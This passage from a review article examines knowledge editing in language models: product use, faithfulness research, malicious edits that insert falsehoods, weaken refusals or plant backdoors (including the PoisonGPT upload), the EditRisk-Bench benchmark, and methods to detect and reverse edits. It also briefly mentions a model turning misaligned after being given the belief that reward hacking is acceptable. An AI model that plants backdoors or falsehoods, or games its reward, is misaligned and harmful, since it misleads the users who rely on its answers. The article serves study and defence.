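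The 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts* has no such lines for Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt tells the model to give the latest information it has, warn that it may be out of date and direct the user to web search. It also contains something very close to a single-fact edit. One line directs people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA, whose helpline has shut down. This line replaces an old answer with a new one and gives the reason for the change, which a fact triple would leave out.

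Anthropic also still uses prompts to supply facts about its models. Its published prompt for the later Claude Fable 5.1 lists the company's current models.

Web search covers most other news. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company gave its models more than 600 prompts about the American midterm elections with search available. Opus 4.7 searched in 92% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 95%, but the test didn't measure whether they then answered correctly. According to Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025), answers based on search include citations, so users can check them. OpenAI also recommends that developers use web search and file search to supply current information missing from a model's training data.

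None of these documents mentions a weight edit, and there seems to be no public evidence that any company corrects facts in a released product by editing its weights. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, so some may do it without announcing it. But the research literature doesn't suggest that the method is ready. As late as December 2025, *EtCon* said that trouble with free generation greatly limited the practical use of existing editors.

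Editing could correct a model for users whom its developer's system prompt doesn't reach. Anthropic's updates to its system prompts apply only to its own apps. Other companies that build products on Claude use a separate interface, so they don't get the corrected helpline unless they add it themselves or use search. A change to the weights would reach all of them. Editing could also help with open models, whose developers don't control the prompts people use after downloading the weights. But those users would have to download the corrected version, and many would keep the old one.

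### Editing as a research instrument

Pinter and Elhadad accept editing as a tool for studying how models work and how robust they are. A researcher can throw the edited model away afterwards, so accumulated damage and outdated facts matter much less. Such work continues in papers such as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces an interactive tool for examining how editing methods behave and what they change.

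Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use edits to study the explanations that models give for their answers. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer. Researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness, but they are hard to test because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. Editing can create cases where the reason is known.

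Suppose a researcher edits one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no. "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good measure F, applied to the first copy M, should give the faithful explanation e a higher score than the unfaithful one e′. Over a set Z of such pairs, the measure's own score is

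$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e,\,e')\in Z} \mathbb{1}\{F_M(e) > F_M(e')\}$$

A measure that scored at random would be right half the time, so its D would be 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of task. None beat 0.5 consistently. The most reliable one rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight tests.

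Some measures scored close to zero, partly because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A measure that can only return "faithful" or "unfaithful" will often give both explanations the same score. When the researchers changed one such measure to return a graded score, its result on fact-checking questions rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

Most of the edits in this study put the new fact in the prompt. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, leaving out the multi-step task because its facts didn't fit MEMIT's format. Results from the two methods had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, although MEMIT's scores were lower overall and the order of the measures changed somewhat.

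The approach works only if the edit changes the model's reasons. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities that each edited model assigned to the two explanations. The faithful one should be more probable, and it was in nearly all the fact-checking cases but in fewer than half of the analogy cases, where the edits replaced well-known capitals with other cities. A low score on the analogy task could therefore mean either a bad measure or a failed edit. The same problem would arise if an edit only tied the word "Berlin" to the question, since the model would then have no new belief about capitals for its explanation to reflect.

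In the more recent *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a language model acting as an agent edits the weights of a smaller model to study how the smaller model works. As a control, the study also makes random edits of the same size, which helps to separate the effect of a particular edit from that of disturbing the weights at all. A separate check distinguishes edits that change how the small model solves a problem from those that only change how it writes the answer.

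## Misuse of editing and its use for safety

Most edits in the research literature insert falsehoods, and someone who wants to spread one can use the same software. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes editing a serious and neglected safety risk. They reason that editing suits people with bad intentions, that researchers have already demonstrated harmful uses, that altered models circulate without checks, and that few users or institutions know about the problem.

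### The case that editing is dangerous

Editing takes little time or data, and the tools are easy to obtain. Free packages such as EasyEdit come with working examples, and most editors need only one example of the new fact. Once someone has trained MEND's editing network, ten edits to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model take less than seven seconds, while MEMIT needs almost 170. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on tampered AI models, reports that inserting a behaviour by editing generally takes orders of magnitude fewer examples than fine-tuning.

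The evidence that edits work well and go unnoticed is weaker. Youssef and colleagues cite ROME's 99.8% edit success and 88.1% generalisation on ZsRE with GPT-2 XL, and the high locality scores of most editors. These scores come from the lenient tests that later studies criticised.

Researchers have edited models to insert false medical claims and prejudice, to weaken their refusal of harmful requests, and to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. If a bank screened loan applications with a backdoored model, anyone who knew the trigger could get a loan. Edits can also have effects beyond their target. Canyu Chen and colleagues inserted one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 and found more bias in most of the other categories they tested.

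On sites such as Hugging Face, people can upload modified models, and nobody verifies that a model results from the training its publisher describes. A model advertised as good at summarising news could do that well and still repeat a political falsehood. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (Ripa, 2023) mentions a demonstration called PoisonGPT, which showed that a model with an edited-in falsehood could be uploaded to Hugging Face undetected. Its makers then told Hugging Face.

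A user who notices a wrong answer will probably put it down to ordinary model error. According to Youssef and colleagues, the people most at risk are those who read a model's text without knowing where it came from. Users of ChatGPT or Claude are less exposed because the developer controls the weights, although a dishonest employee could still alter them. Unedited models also produce bias and misinformation, but tests for these problems measure broad patterns and could miss a single altered answer.

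Youssef and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Verification.** Someone checks that a published model really results from the training its publisher claims.
- **Declarations.** Hosting sites give badges and better placement to publishers who disclose their edits.
- **Protected models.** Developers train models so that any edit made without a private key ruins them.
- **Inspection and repair.** Researchers develop ways to find edits in a model's weights and undo them.

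A voluntary badge would do little to stop a publisher who intends to deceive, and Youssef and colleagues accept that protected models may be hard to build. Verification seems most useful because it would cover every kind of tampering, but it would require publishers to share their data and someone to pay for the checks.

### Which failures would hinder misuse

Malicious editing may be a risk despite the evidence that edits work badly. Youssef and colleagues argue that small changes to the methods easily fix the side effects. That was too optimistic for long sequences of edits, since even a corrected ROME scored near zero after 1,000 edits in the Mirage study. But a malicious editor may not need a long sequence. An honest editor needs a model that gets many facts right, draws the right conclusions from them and keeps its other abilities, while a malicious editor may be able to mislead people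 by changing one answer to one common question.

Accumulated damage therefore offers little protection against misuse, and neither does a model's failure to draw further conclusions from an edit, as long as users ask only the direct question. Low success rates also offer little protection, because someone who wants a single false answer can check that the edit works before publishing the model. They are a bigger problem for an honest editor with 1,000 errors to fix, who would still have 415 left at ROME's 58.5% success rate in free generation.

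Other failures of editing would make misuse less effective. An edit that works for only one wording misses the many users who phrase the question differently, and the true answer may return during a longer conversation, in the model's reasoning or after fine-tuning. A false story with many connected details is harder to insert than a single fact, and an edit that also changes neighbouring facts gives testers more chances to notice it. Some users would still see the false answer despite these weaknesses.

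Editing is also only one way to tamper with a model. A group with a modest budget could instead train the model on synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, and instil false beliefs that are more robust than those produced by editing. Defences that detect only the traces of editing would therefore leave much of the danger in place.

### A benchmark for malicious edits

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines existing datasets into 6,863 test items. Of these, 5,936 concern misinformation, 800 unsafe behaviour and 127 bias. Most of the misinformation items are questions that require two or more facts to answer.

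The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Portability here covers related questions, such as those that use another name for the subject. The last two columns show how often the final answer to a multi-step question followed from the inserted facts.

| Editor | Edit success | Portability | Locality | Multi-step, before | Multi-step, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge Neurons | 21.1 | 21.4 | 95.8 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
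| ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| IKE | 60.3 | 51.5 | 64.1 | 13.8 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 13.3 | 47.9 |

ROME inserted almost every false answer but raised the multi-step figure by only about five points. The abstract's claim that malicious editing can "reliably induce incorrect or unsafe reasoning" is too strong for ROME and MEMIT. However, an edit could also turn a correct conclusion into some other wrong one, which these figures would not count. The tables of attack success cover only misinformation, so they don't support the paper's statement that bias and unsafe behaviour follow the same trend. WISE's perfect scores probably reflect lenient scoring, since WISE did very poorly in both studies that used free generation.

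Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 with methods that supply the false facts from outside the weights. With the most effective method, about 70% of final answers followed from the false facts when the researchers inserted the facts for one test case at a time, and about 46% when they inserted those for all 3,000 cases together. They conclude that advanced models can be highly vulnerable. But a model that uses retrieval is supposed to follow the facts it receives, and an attacker would need some control over the prompt or the document store to supply false ones.

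Edits that reflect real changes in the world carry over to multi-step questions more often than edits that insert false facts. When Llama 3 was edited with ROME, 45.6% of its multi-step answers were consistent with the edit for real updates, compared with 21.0% for false facts. Mao and colleagues attribute this difference to plausibility. However, 76% of the questions about real updates have only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts.

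To test whether the edits would go unnoticed, the researchers made five edits per dataset and gave the models four general tests. After ROME inserted misinformation into Llama 3, no score fell by more than 1.3 points. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are of little use here because the unedited models scored far above what they normally achieve, with Llama 3 at 99.6% and Llama 2 7B at 92.3%. General tests would probably miss a ROME edit, but the locality column suggests that a tester would have a better chance of finding it by asking about closely related facts.

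### Detecting and reversing edits

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) treats detecting edits as a classification problem. A tester asks the model about a fact, records its hidden states or next-token probabilities, and trains a simple classifier to decide whether the answer comes from an edit. Because the tester has no list of malicious edits to train on, they can make edits in another version of the same base model and use those. ROME and MEMIT edits are easier to detect because they make the model unusually confident. Edits made by learned editors such as MEND are harder to detect, and Youssef and colleagues report that detection remains difficult for one of these editors, MALMEN, especially on unfamiliar data. Mao and colleagues also found that such classifiers generalise poorly to editing methods they were not trained on.

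The tester also has to know which facts to check. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time for both edited and unedited facts, and a tester checks 10,000 facts, one of which has been edited to be false. The classifier will probably flag that fact, but it will also flag about 500 unedited ones.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents EditScope, a method that uses only the edited model's weights and so needs no list of suspect facts. The researchers made hundreds of edits, put each edited matrix into the model in turn, and trained another part of the model to output the inserted answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. The trained model can then output the inserted answer for an edited matrix that was not used in training.

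To undo an edit, they split the edited matrix W′ into components by singular value decomposition and remove the k strongest:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \tilde W = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}$$

The idea is that an edit makes the new answer so prominent that it lies mostly in the strongest components. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's correction, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several components. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the researchers identified the inserted answer, and the percentage in which the model's next token returned to the original after reversal. All figures are for single edits.

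| Editor | Model | Inserted answer identified | Original answer restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 |

Youssef and colleagues think EditScope works mainly because the model overfits to the new answer. If so, overfitting makes an edit both a poor update and easy to trace, and edits made with better methods will be harder to trace. EditScope already fails almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit.

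The reversal figures use the best k for each model, which the researchers found by comparing the results with the original answers. A defender without the original model couldn't do that. For ROME, the choice of k matters little once it is large enough. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best result required removing 2,162 components, roughly half of those in each edited matrix. The study's main test of whether reversal harms general ability covered only ROME edits with 15 components removed, so it offers little reassurance about removing so many.

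Removing the strongest components also removes useful edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo only selected edits by shrinking individual entries within those components. They made 100 ROME edits to Llama 3 with CounterFact facts and reversed 50 of them together. Agreement with the original model on the reversed facts rose from 28% to 76%, and 84% of the answers they wanted to keep stayed the same. With AlphaEdit, the figures after reversal were 50% and 57%. Editing the 50 facts back restored about as many and preserved more of the others, although on ZsRE the new method preserved more. Both methods work only if someone has already identified the bad edits.

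An inspector who also has the original weights can learn much more. ROME's change to the weights contains the key of the edited subject, so comparing the two versions of the model can reveal whom or what the edit was about. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered over 99% of the subjects edited in Llama 3 8B Instruct, given a list of candidates that included the right ones. They present this as a privacy risk, because an edit meant to delete a private fact about someone could point to that person. It could also help an inspector, since the original of an altered open model is usually public. But if the publisher has also fine-tuned the model, the edit is mixed in with many other changes. Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that hides the subject among decoys, which would protect malicious editors as well as honest ones.

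Language models have begun to do such inspections themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the frontier model Astra read the weights of small language models without running any code. It flagged a model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7. But *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that nobody had tested enough clean models to set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. These inspections were for hidden behaviours, and a single altered fact may be harder to find.

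### Editing as a tool for alignment

Some researchers hope to use editing to make models safer. Baixiang Huang and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset behind EditRisk-Bench's items on unsafe behaviour, say that model editing can steer an agent towards either ethical or harmful behaviour.

Ripa gives two reasons why some future form of editing might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The first is John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search". If researchers understood a model's internals well enough to find the process that searches for ways to reach a goal, they could point that process at a better goal. The second is that an automated system that searches a model for dangerous behaviour and its internal causes might also repair what it finds.

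Ripa doubts that editing facts can make a model safe. Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from helping people find poisonous mushrooms, and replaces everything the chatbot knows about them with random answers. If the model has a harmful goal, the edit doesn't remove it. The model could still exaggerate the health benefits of wild mushrooms, dismiss warnings about foraging, or learn the missing facts from a document that a user supplies. The developer would also need a complete list of the relevant facts, and for a less concrete goal it may be unclear which facts matter.

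The objection is weaker for a model that has no harmful goal and merely answers whatever people ask. Removing knowledge from such a model could prevent some harm, but it could also cause some. For example, a chatbot that has lost its information about death cap mushrooms can't warn a forager who has picked one.

A model's beliefs influence its behaviour, so changing a fact could sometimes change what it does. But Jose and Stastny's model became misaligned even after they inserted the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. Although they did not use an editor, their result supports Ripa's doubt that new facts are enough.

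Ripa therefore wants research to move from editing facts to editing decisions and goals, and to test edits on models that act in simulated environments. To edit a goal, researchers would first have to find where a model represents it, if it does so in any one place. A successful edit is poor evidence that they have found that place, since Yang and colleagues could insert new answers almost anywhere in Llama 3.
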